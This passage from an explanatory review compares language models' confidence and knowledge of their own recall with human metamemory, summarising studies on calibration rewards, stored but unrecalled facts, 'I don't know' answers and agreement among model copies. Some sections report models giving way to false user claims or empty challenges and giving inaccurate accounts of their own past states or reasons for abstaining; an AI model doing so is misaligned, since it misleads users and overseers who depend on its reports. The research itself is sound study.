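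The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scores as we would expect if it always gave 100% confidence. Its calibration error equals its error rate, and its AUROC is no better than chance. Its calibration error on HotpotQA is lower than the pretrained model's only because it answers more questions correctly.

The calibration reward reduced calibration error much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

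#### Later rewards

Researchers have since tried other ways to reward accurate confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when agreement among its sampled answers tracks whether they are correct, without asking it for a number. Meyer and colleagues describe two other methods with different aims. LoVeC trains a model to attach a confidence to each statement in a long answer, and ORCE trains answers and confidence separately.

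*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some rewards made models less accurate than those trained for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions. Even among sounder rewards, some tended to produce overconfidence and others underconfidence.

Damani and colleagues' formula suggests one reason why accuracy on hard questions might suffer. Under a reward for accuracy alone, raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% gains 0.05 points, the same as raising it from 80% to 85%. Under their reward, the first improvement gains less than 0.01 points and the second about 0.08. A model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right, but it has much less to gain from improving on questions it usually gets wrong.

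#### A failed experiment and its rescue

For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli registered a plan before collecting the evaluation data, including a rule for when to stop. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli used those answers to train it to state a confidence, from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that training wouldn't teach it wrong answers.

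The experiment failed. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by almost always giving 95% as its confidence. The registered rule was to stop after such a result.

Cacioli then restored the missing questions in an unplanned exploratory test, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.50, so the improvement depended on matching confidence to the right questions. But the trained model's stated confidence was almost always either 95% or 5%. It was right 77% of the time at 95% and 22% of the time at 5%, a calibration error of about 0.18. It had learned to sort its answers without learning how likely each group was to be right.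 Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%.

The rescue suggests that confidence training needs examples of doubt, but it was a single run on one small model, and its method was changed after the first result. A new registered experiment without the filter would be a much stronger test.

#### Whether the gains carry over

The improvements only partly carry over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues' model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on the six other tests as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. It also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics instead, its AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

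The other tests included two sets of recall questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but the averages also include tests of reasoning and mathematics. The averages are therefore only indirect evidence about confidence in recalled facts.

After Cacioli's model trained on trivia, its AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.54 to 0.62 and its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. The accuracy gain is surprising for a model trained only on trivia. Training also changed the format of its answers, and Cacioli couldn't determine how much that contributed.

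These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger model's stated confidence can be a good guide to whether it recalls trivia correctly, as it is for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. But tests of finished models can't show whether this comes from training for calibration, wider knowledge or something else in their development.

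## Experiments on what models know about their own recall

The research on models so far concerns whether an answer is right. The Jane Doe case also depended on whether she could have recalled the memory earlier, and on whether it came from the event or from the accusation. Researchers can ask both questions about a language model. Earlier recall is easier to check in a model than in a person. Nobody can question Jane Doe again as she was in 1994, but a model's weights don't change between conversations, so a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times from the same starting state, or reword it, and see what the model was able to recall.

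### Facts that models store but don't produce

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answer to each was someone's spouse, the author of a book, a record label or a manufacturer. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong.

They then tested whether the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. They paired each right answer with wrong ones and measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Some scores came from the model's output, such as the token probability of the answer. Another came from a probe of the model's activations as it processed the question and a proposed answer. Measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the probe than with the best output-based score.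 The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list of answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

The probe compares answers to the same question, so it can't succeed just by detecting which questions look hard. It could still have learned general signs of a plausible answer from its 2,000 training questions. It also tests something closer to recognition than recall, and recognition is easier for both models and people. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) found that even small models that had seen examples only a few times in training recognised them better than people do in similar tests. The models' ability to reproduce the same examples fell steeply within ten further training updates.

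Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 models, including much larger ones, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two questions followed the order of the text, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two reversed it, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first.

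The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all of four other tests. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each test independently, it would seem to store 99% of the facts and know only 72%. The test results are unlikely to be independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

Comparisons between kinds of facts are better evidence, because the same rules apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. It directly recalled 85% of the stored popular facts but only 63% of the stored obscure ones. GPT-5 scored 83% on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When the models could choose from a list, however, reversed questions were no harder. A model can evidently recognise a link between a band and a club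 even if it fails to name the band when asked about the club. Human recall depends on the cue in a similar way.

### How reasoning helps recall

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason before they answer, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, when a little more effort sometimes brings it back.

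Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They switched reasoning on and off in two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3 32B, and drew up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models gave at least one right answer to more questions, in one case nearly twice as many. Accuracy on a single attempt also rose, which suggests that the gain did not come only from more varied guessing.

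Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 21% on one set of questions and 46% on another. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26% and 55%. On the first set, the benefit increased up to about 2,000 tokens of repetition and then declined.

Related facts seem to account for most of the rest. When the researchers extracted a short list of facts from the model's reasoning and gave it to the same model with reasoning switched off, the model recovered most of the improvement. They removed statements that gave the answer outright, but the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, which may sometimes have helped the model. However, when the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

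Even a model that reasons before answering may not recall everything it can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to "think step-by-step" improved their answers to trivia questions, although the models don't need this instruction for mathematics. A single failure to recall a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

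### What "I don't know" is worth

A model's own statement that it doesn't know might be better evidence. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and decisions by the Federal Reserve. In one task, models had to choose the right value from three or four options. In another, they had to choose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value".

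The accuracy figures in the table exclude numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random choice would score about 27%.

| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
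| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two small Qwen models said they knew roughly 70% of the facts but scored only slightly better than chance. GPT-5 underestimated what it knew. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but then chose the correct answer, 55.51, when guessing.

We can calculate how much evidence a denial provides, as we did for Arnold and Lindsay's students. GPT-5's accuracy dropped sharply for facts dated after the third quarter of 2024. It denied knowing 46% of the facts up to then and practically all of the later ones, so a denial roughly doubles the odds that a fact is from the later period. For Llama 3.3 70B, a denial multiplies those odds by about 3.5, and for the other two large models by less than 2. GPT-5's denials are poor evidence that it has no information about a fact, because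 it chose the right value for 75% of the earlier facts it denied knowing, compared with 33% of the later ones.

GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. This may still be reasonable. The options were about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough idea of the price at the time might be enough to choose correctly. A person with the same rough idea would probably also say that she didn't know the price to the cent.

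A model's "I don't know" seems more informative when it has no options to choose from. When Kalai's team told GPT-5-mini to guess at questions it would otherwise have declined, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. This comparison involves different models and questions, but it suggests that "I don't know" is better evidence that a model can't produce an answer than that it couldn't recognise one.

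The wording of a prompt can also change how often a model denies knowing something. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each value, then asked again with an instruction to answer as if the date were just before the outcome. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models sometimes chose "Unknown" as their answer. When that option was removed, they got about 66% of those questions right. Guessing would have scored 50%, so they probably knew the answer to about a third of them. Yet when the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, they attributed it to the question being unanswerable in at least 94% of cases.

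Other evidence is more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) trained models on the diaries of fictitious people and then asked the models for everything they knew about a topic. To do this well, a model has to stop when it has run out of memories instead of inventing more. Every model family in the study showed some ability to do this once the models were large enough.

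#### Reports about an earlier state

Suppose a model declines a question, then answers it and says it knew the answer all along. The model generates that claim from the conversation so far. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows why such a claim proves little. In a game where a model was supposed to have secretly chosen one of ten possibilities, its later answers were spread across all ten, with no sign that it had settled on one. Once the model had named a choice, its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time. Someone who saw only this agreement might conclude that the model had held the choice from the start.

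Jane Doe's report that she hadn't remembered the bath since she was six was also an inference she made at seventeen. With a model, unlike with Jane Doe, a researcher can check such a report by restarting the model from its earlier state.

### Whether models can tell what was in their training data

A model's report of when its training data end is one of the easiest claims about its sources to check. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared such reports with how well models answered questions about dated events. GPT-OSS-120B reported a cutoff of September 2021, but its answers became unreliable only after September 2023, and its developer, OpenAI, gives a date in mid-2024. In Qian and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know values until early 2023. GPT-5's accuracy and its claims both ended in the quarter OpenAI gives as its cutoff. These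 measured dates are approximate, since a different threshold widened the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six.

Models may learn what to say about themselves without having any special access to how they were trained. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found no instances of the phrase "as an AI language model" in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, but the phrase was common in the post-training data it examined. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models records of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave. Their predictions were no better than when they were given another model's records, and an outside model given the same records predicted their behaviour more accurately. These results give little reason to assume that a model has privileged knowledge of itself, though the predictions weren't about memory.

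#### Checks against open training sets

It is harder to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Most developers don't publish their data, but those of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models do. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted the exact copies of sentences from six novels in both sets of training data, then measured each model's loss on those sentences, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If repeated exposure makes a sentence familiar, sentences with more copies should have lower loss.

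The loss of a small OLMo 2 model separated ordinary sentences the model had seen from ones it hadn't with an AUROC of 0.60. Sentences with hundreds of copies were no easier to identify than those with fewer than ten. The AUROC was 0.83 for twelve famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. But famous lines are common in any large collection of text, so the higher AUROC doesn't show whether the model's own exposure made the difference.

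Comparing two models on the same sentence helps separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo 2's training data and about ten times in Pythia's, so it should be relatively easier for OLMo 2. Across 747 sentences, the relationship between the models' difference in exposure and their difference in difficulty was barely detectable, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters.

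For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an even more controlled experiment. They repeated one stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with added documents that the original model had not seen at that stage, then compared the two versions. Training on a document made it more predictable to the model on average, but the effect varied too much to identify individual documents reliably. With 13 matched pairs of documents, they could usually detect that the model had trained on a collection as a whole.

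Both studies measured the models instead of asking them, but they suggest limits on how reliable a self-report could be. A model that used familiarity to judge whether it had seen a text would often be wrong, because familiarity depends on much besides exposure. When Nik Khah changed one word in a sentence, the original was easier for models to predict in more than 90% of cases. The difference was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so it probably reflects the novelist's better choice of word. Reciting a text doesn't prove that a model was trained on it either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed passages from the training data and found that a newly trained model could still complete some of them word for word.

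A model's activations may indicate whether it was trained on a passage better than its token probabilities do. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a classifier based on activations separated "seen" from "unseen" Wikipedia passages with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95, while measures based on token probability stayed below 0.60. However, the "seen" passages dated from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The models are years newer than both sets and may have trained on both, so the classifier may have detected the age of the text rather than whether the model had seen it.

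There is stronger evidence that activations show whether an answer came from training or from a document in the prompt. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to tell these apart in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two other sets of questions, it was right 92–99% of the time. But the probe doesn't identify which training text an answer came from. *DebugLM* (2026) labeled each text with its source during training, and its models could then report those sources accurately. This can't be done for a model that already exists. Models can therefore learn to report where they learned something, but ordinary training gives them little information about it.

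### Telling supplied words from self-generated ones

*Reality monitoring*, a form of source monitoring, is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Jane Doe needed it to decide whether she remembered a bath or a picture she had formed from the accusation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families.

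Each trial used a pair of words. The researchers either supplied both words and asked the model to copy the second, or supplied only the first and asked the model to generate the second. The model then judged whether the second word had been supplied or generated, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word immediately. They identified all of their own words correctly. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 100% for Llama 3.3 70B to 48% for Gemma 3 12B in one version of the task. Models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, and this was the best predictor of a wrong judgement. A model that calls such a word its own is arguably right, because the word it wrote was not the one supplied.

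In the second experiment, a model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the test. Accuracy averaged 66% for supplied words but fell to 48% for self-generated words, slightly worse than guessing, and copying errors no longer explained the mistakes.

The averages hide a strong bias. Half of the conversations included feedback after each response, such as whether the last judgement was right.

| | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
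|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| Feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models called most words supplied, so they scored well on supplied words and badly on their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B even misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. Feedback removed the bias on average but didn't make the models better at telling the two kinds of word apart, and Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers systematically. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. In the shorter conversations without feedback, it told the two kinds apart about as well as an unbiased judge who is right 84% of the time.

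Confidence had tracked accuracy when the models judged each word immediately, but after the delay it no longer did. Within a conversation, the average confidence in right and wrong judgements differed by only 0.001 points. Models were 0.06 points more confident in right judgements than in wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points less confident with it. Confidence depended mostly on which model was judging.

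This experiment tests memory of a conversation, not of training. The "delay" consisted of more text, not more time, and in principle the model could still consult the earlier exchange. The researchers left the software's limit on text length at its default. If the software dropped the beginning of some conversations, the models would have lacked the information they needed. Training leaves no such transcript, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell where it learned a fact.

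### Pushback and the model's own earlier answer

Many experiments test whether a model changes its answer when challenged. An earlier study summarised in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4–11% of answers, but a false claim by the user changed 15–34%. Such studies use different models, tasks and wording, so there is no single rate at which models change their answers when challenged.

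*Not One Belief* found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers to factual questions without leading them to correct wrong ones, although a challenge could in principle help a model recall something it had missed, as reasoning does. Whether the user named another answer mattered much more than whether the user disagreed. Kelley and Lindsay's participants were similarly influenced by answers they had just read.

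High confidence only partly protects a model from false suggestions. According to *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), models resist them better on questions they usually get right, yet GPT-4 has changed answers that it gave with 98.9% confidence.

#### A controlled version of the tapes

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to showing Jane Doe her own tapes, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from token probabilities. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The model also saw made-up advice presented as coming from another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and came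 with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%.

When the advice was blank, the model never changed its first answer if that answer was visible, but it changed about 12% of its answers if the first answer was hidden. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence to about 21 percentage points above the appropriate level, although it added no new information. With the answer hidden, the model's confidence was almost exactly right.

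In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. It changed 75% of these planted answers, compared with 9% of its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. It still kept about a quarter of the planted errors on a task it could do perfectly, although misleading advice may explain some of them.

Disagreement had the opposite effect on confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, or 63% confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have on average. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 36%, and it would switch answers. Agreement raised its confidence by only about 10% more than it should have. When an adviser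 with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed, the model still changed about half of the answers it had given with 77% confidence, even though such advice carries no information when there are two options.

Jane Doe's situation was most like the condition in which the model saw its earlier answer but received no advice. The tapes showed her an earlier account much like the one she had just given, and her belief grew stronger, as Gemma's confidence did. Kumaran and colleagues could measure the effect of seeing the earlier answer by asking the same model the same question with and without it. That comparison was impossible for Jane Doe, because once she had seen the tapes, nobody could find out what she would have believed without them.

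Jane Doe's earlier statements could also be worth more as evidence than Gemma's first answer. Gemma's first answer came from the same weights as its second, so seeing it should not have changed the model's confidence. At six, Jane Doe was eleven years closer to the event and may have known things she had forgotten by seventeen.

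## Where model confidence differs from human metamemory

Most studies of language models' confidence include no people, so comparisons with human metamemory usually rely on separate experiments with different questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks. Two of their five studies used predictions of football results and Oscar winners. The other three tested whether people and models could judge their own performance, and whether taking a test improved that judgement.

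### Estimating a score before and after a test

In one of these three studies, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. They estimated their total score after a practice round and again at the end, without learning which answers were right. On average, they expected to get 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. The average gap between a person's estimate and their score shrank from 2.9 sketches to 2.4.

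ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 of 20 sketches, about as many as the people did, after predicting 13.2. Afterwards it estimated that it had recognised 16.1, and the average error of its estimates rose from 1.5 to 3.7. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise 10 sketches, recognised fewer than one, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations. The two remaining studies, both quizzes with two options per question, support this less clearly. One covered obscure figures, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other covered unpublished facts about an unnamed university. Each quiz had 110 human participants and 100 runs of each model. Cash and colleagues used newer versions of Gemini and Sonnet for the university quiz.

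| | General quiz (22 questions): right | Estimate before / after | University quiz (30 questions): right | Estimate before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 / 9.7 | 15.5 | 18.0 / 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 / 17.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 / 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 / 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.8 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 / 15.1 | 19.3 | 18.9 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 / 13.7 | 14.1 | 18.0 / 17.5 |

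On the general quiz, people's average estimate moved away from their real score and ended below the score of 11 they could expect from guessing. On the university quiz, their average estimate moved closer to their real score, but the drop in their average error was only borderline significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell on both quizzes, and Sonnet's fell on one. The results show that GPT-4o and Gemini didn't benefit from taking these tests, but they don't show that models in general can't benefit.

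Neither quiz provides much evidence about recalled facts, because people scored close to chance on both, and confidence can't track accuracy when nearly every answer is a guess. People's average AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.57, and the models' ranged from 0.53 to 0.66. On the university quiz, participants' estimates of how many answers they got right were off by more than four questions on average, while someone who always estimated half would have been off by about two.

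The models also had an advantage in estimating their total scores. A hundred runs of one model resemble one person taking the test a hundred times, so their scores vary less than those of 110 different people. Sonnet could have estimated 19 on every run of the university quiz and been off by only about one question, which is roughly how far off its actual estimates were.

In their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) add that AUROC tends to rise with accuracy and that Cash and colleagues didn't correct for this. Sonnet had the highest accuracy and AUROC on the general quiz. But accuracy can't fully explain the differences in AUROC, because Gemini had the lowest accuracy and the second-highest AUROC.

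### What people and models have in common

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models for this pattern in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Some of these models are newer than the chatbots Cash and colleagues tested, which date from 2023 to early 2025.

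The researchers varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking each model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age. The model also stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers used American life tables to find the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81% when the true chance was 92%. Between the one-year and 20-year ranges, their confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the true chance rose by 82.

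The pattern was much weaker in the five models sold as reasoning models, such as GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other six. This task depends more on estimating probabilities than on recall, but recall tests fit the same pattern, with small models far too sure of their answers to hard questions and DeepSeek Flash underconfident about easy trivia when asked in a second request.

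People and models may judge their answers differently despite the shared pattern, because any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Model confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. According to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), asking for confidence before the answer, in a separate request, reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions and made models respond to difficulty more as people do.

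Both people and models also mistake familiarity for knowledge, as in Chandler's photograph experiments and Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy. Both can also be swayed by a list of plausible answers or by an adviser who disagrees. This suggestibility complicates the measure used in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024), which counts a model as more confident if it keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. A model that gives way easily looks unsure by that measure, even if it gave its first answer a high probability.

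Steyvers and Peters see another parallel between agreement among a model's sampled answers and Koriat's theory that people feel sure when the clues they draw from memory agree. The parallel is loose because Koriat's theory describes how a person comes to feel confident, whereas in sampling a researcher draws ten answers from a model and counts how many match. A model that gives 90% confidence in a single reply has not drawn and compared several answers in this way.

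### Remembering where a fact came from

People sometimes remember learning a fact. If a colleague says she heard a figure in a lecture last month, you can ask who gave the lecture and look for the slides. Her memory of the occasion may be wrong, as the rape victim's was when she identified Donald Thomson, but it gives you something to check.

A model's weights normally hold no record of when or where the model learned a fact. The model can name a source, but it produces the name in the same way as the fact, and both may be wrong. The name adds little support for the answer unless the source exists and someone reads it.

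Models may also have trouble separating other people's beliefs from their own. Steyvers and Peters cite an experiment in which models and people interpreted other speakers' uncertain statements, such as a claim that something is "likely". When judging how confident the speaker was, models were influenced by their own beliefs about the claim more than people were. If someone asks a model how sure an expert is of a claim, the answer may partly reflect how plausible the model finds it.

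### Asking the same question again

Recalling something can change a person's memory, so a witness has only one first test, and nobody can repeat a badly run one.

Answering a question changes only the conversation that the software feeds back to a model, not the model's weights. ChatGPT-4's estimate of its score rose by about three sketches during a single conversation. The way a conversation is divided into turns can also affect a model's accuracy. When Ranjan and colleagues spread a short task over four turns instead of one, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy at recognising words it had been given and had copied correctly fell from 100% to 54%.

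Researchers can measure a model's unprompted confidence again by starting a new conversation, but they cannot repeat Jane Doe's first attempt to recall the bath.

This advantage depends on still having access to the same model. Cash and colleagues collected their data over about a year and a half, using whatever free version each company then offered. Companies regularly withdraw old versions, but a model stays available to anyone who has downloaded its weights.

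### Confidence that training can change

People judge their memories partly by how easily they come to mind and how familiar they feel, but a model's stated confidence also depends on what its developers rewarded in post-training. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models avoid expressing doubt partly because the people who rate their answers during training prefer answers that sound sure. In a study their review describes, users took longer answers as a sign of greater confidence even when the model's internal confidence was the same.

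Training may also improve confidence judgments more in models than in people. Feedback makes people less overconfident on average, but Steyvers and Peters found no evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Further training can improve models on both counts. After such training, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.83. The gains carried over only partly to other subjects, and they did not carry over between rating confidence in a single answer and choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right.

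A user who has learned that one version of a model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 90% can't assume the same of the next version. What someone learns about a friend's confidence probably stays useful for longer, if Steyvers and Peters are right that people's ability to judge their own answers is fairly fixed.

### Why copies of a model are not separate witnesses

If ten people who have never met describe the same car, their agreement is strong evidence, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Agreement among ten copies of one model is weaker evidence, because the copies have the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes.

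Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters for rough estimates of quantities that nobody would know exactly, then averaged the answers of up to thirty copies of the same model. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have cut the error by 74–79% if the copies' errors had been independent and had no common direction on each question.

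The copies answered separately but missed in the same direction on the same questions. The errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. When N answers have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Thirty copies are therefore equivalent to about 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent answers.

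Letting the copies debate didn't help much. After three rounds, their answers were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers would have seen strong agreement but not the shared error. People show a milder version of the same problem, because averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's.

#### Different models also agree on wrong answers

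Consulting models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

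*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of models and people, though in forecasts rather than memories. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and ten whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6.

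Accounts that agree are not always independent, whether they come from people or models. The consistent accounts that impressed Schooler all came from Jane Doe herself, and agreement among copies of a model calls for the same caution.

### Whether "metamemory" applies to models

Some researchers object to using the word "metamemory" in any of these comparisons. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the view that a program that predicts text has no real cognition to monitor, and that its apparent self-assessment only reproduces patterns in human writing. The survey also finds that researchers use "metacognition" for very different things, including simply revising an answer after feedback.

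Koriat distinguished cues in the task itself, such as how hard a type of question usually is, from cues in the circumstances and in the experience of remembering, such as how easily an answer came. In a more specific version of the objection, Cash and colleagues argue that models can learn the task cues from text but almost certainly lack the experience of remembering. They cite the chatbots' failure to improve after a test as support.

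That evidence is weak, because Haiku improved and the people sometimes didn't. Gemma 3 27B also bases its stated confidence on an assessment it forms just after answering. This process need not involve any experience, but it serves some of the same function as ease of recall in people.

Researchers can study metacognition in animals without self-reports. Rats wait longer for a reward after a choice that is more likely to be right, and their waiting times follow the same pattern as people's confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues drew on such studies to design an experiment in which language models could decline to answer questions. In all four models they analysed, a model's stated confidence helped to predict whether it would decline, even after they accounted for its token probabilities. They make no claim about whether the underlying mechanism resembles that of animals.

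Steyvers and Peters accept behaviour as indirect evidence but regard stated confidence as the true test for models. For recalled facts, behaviour seems the better test. Post-training can change how confident a model says it is without changing what it knows, so a choice with something at stake may be harder to fake than a stated confidence level.

#### Shortcuts and self-knowledge

Good performance on a confidence test can also mislead, because a model may achieve it by noticing that a question looks hard, without detecting anything about its own memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that people use such cues too. In one experiment, people expected to remember words in large print better the next day, but their confidence had no meaningful correlation with what they remembered. Psychologists still count this as a judgement about memory, so relying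 on surface cues doesn't by itself rule out metamemory in models.

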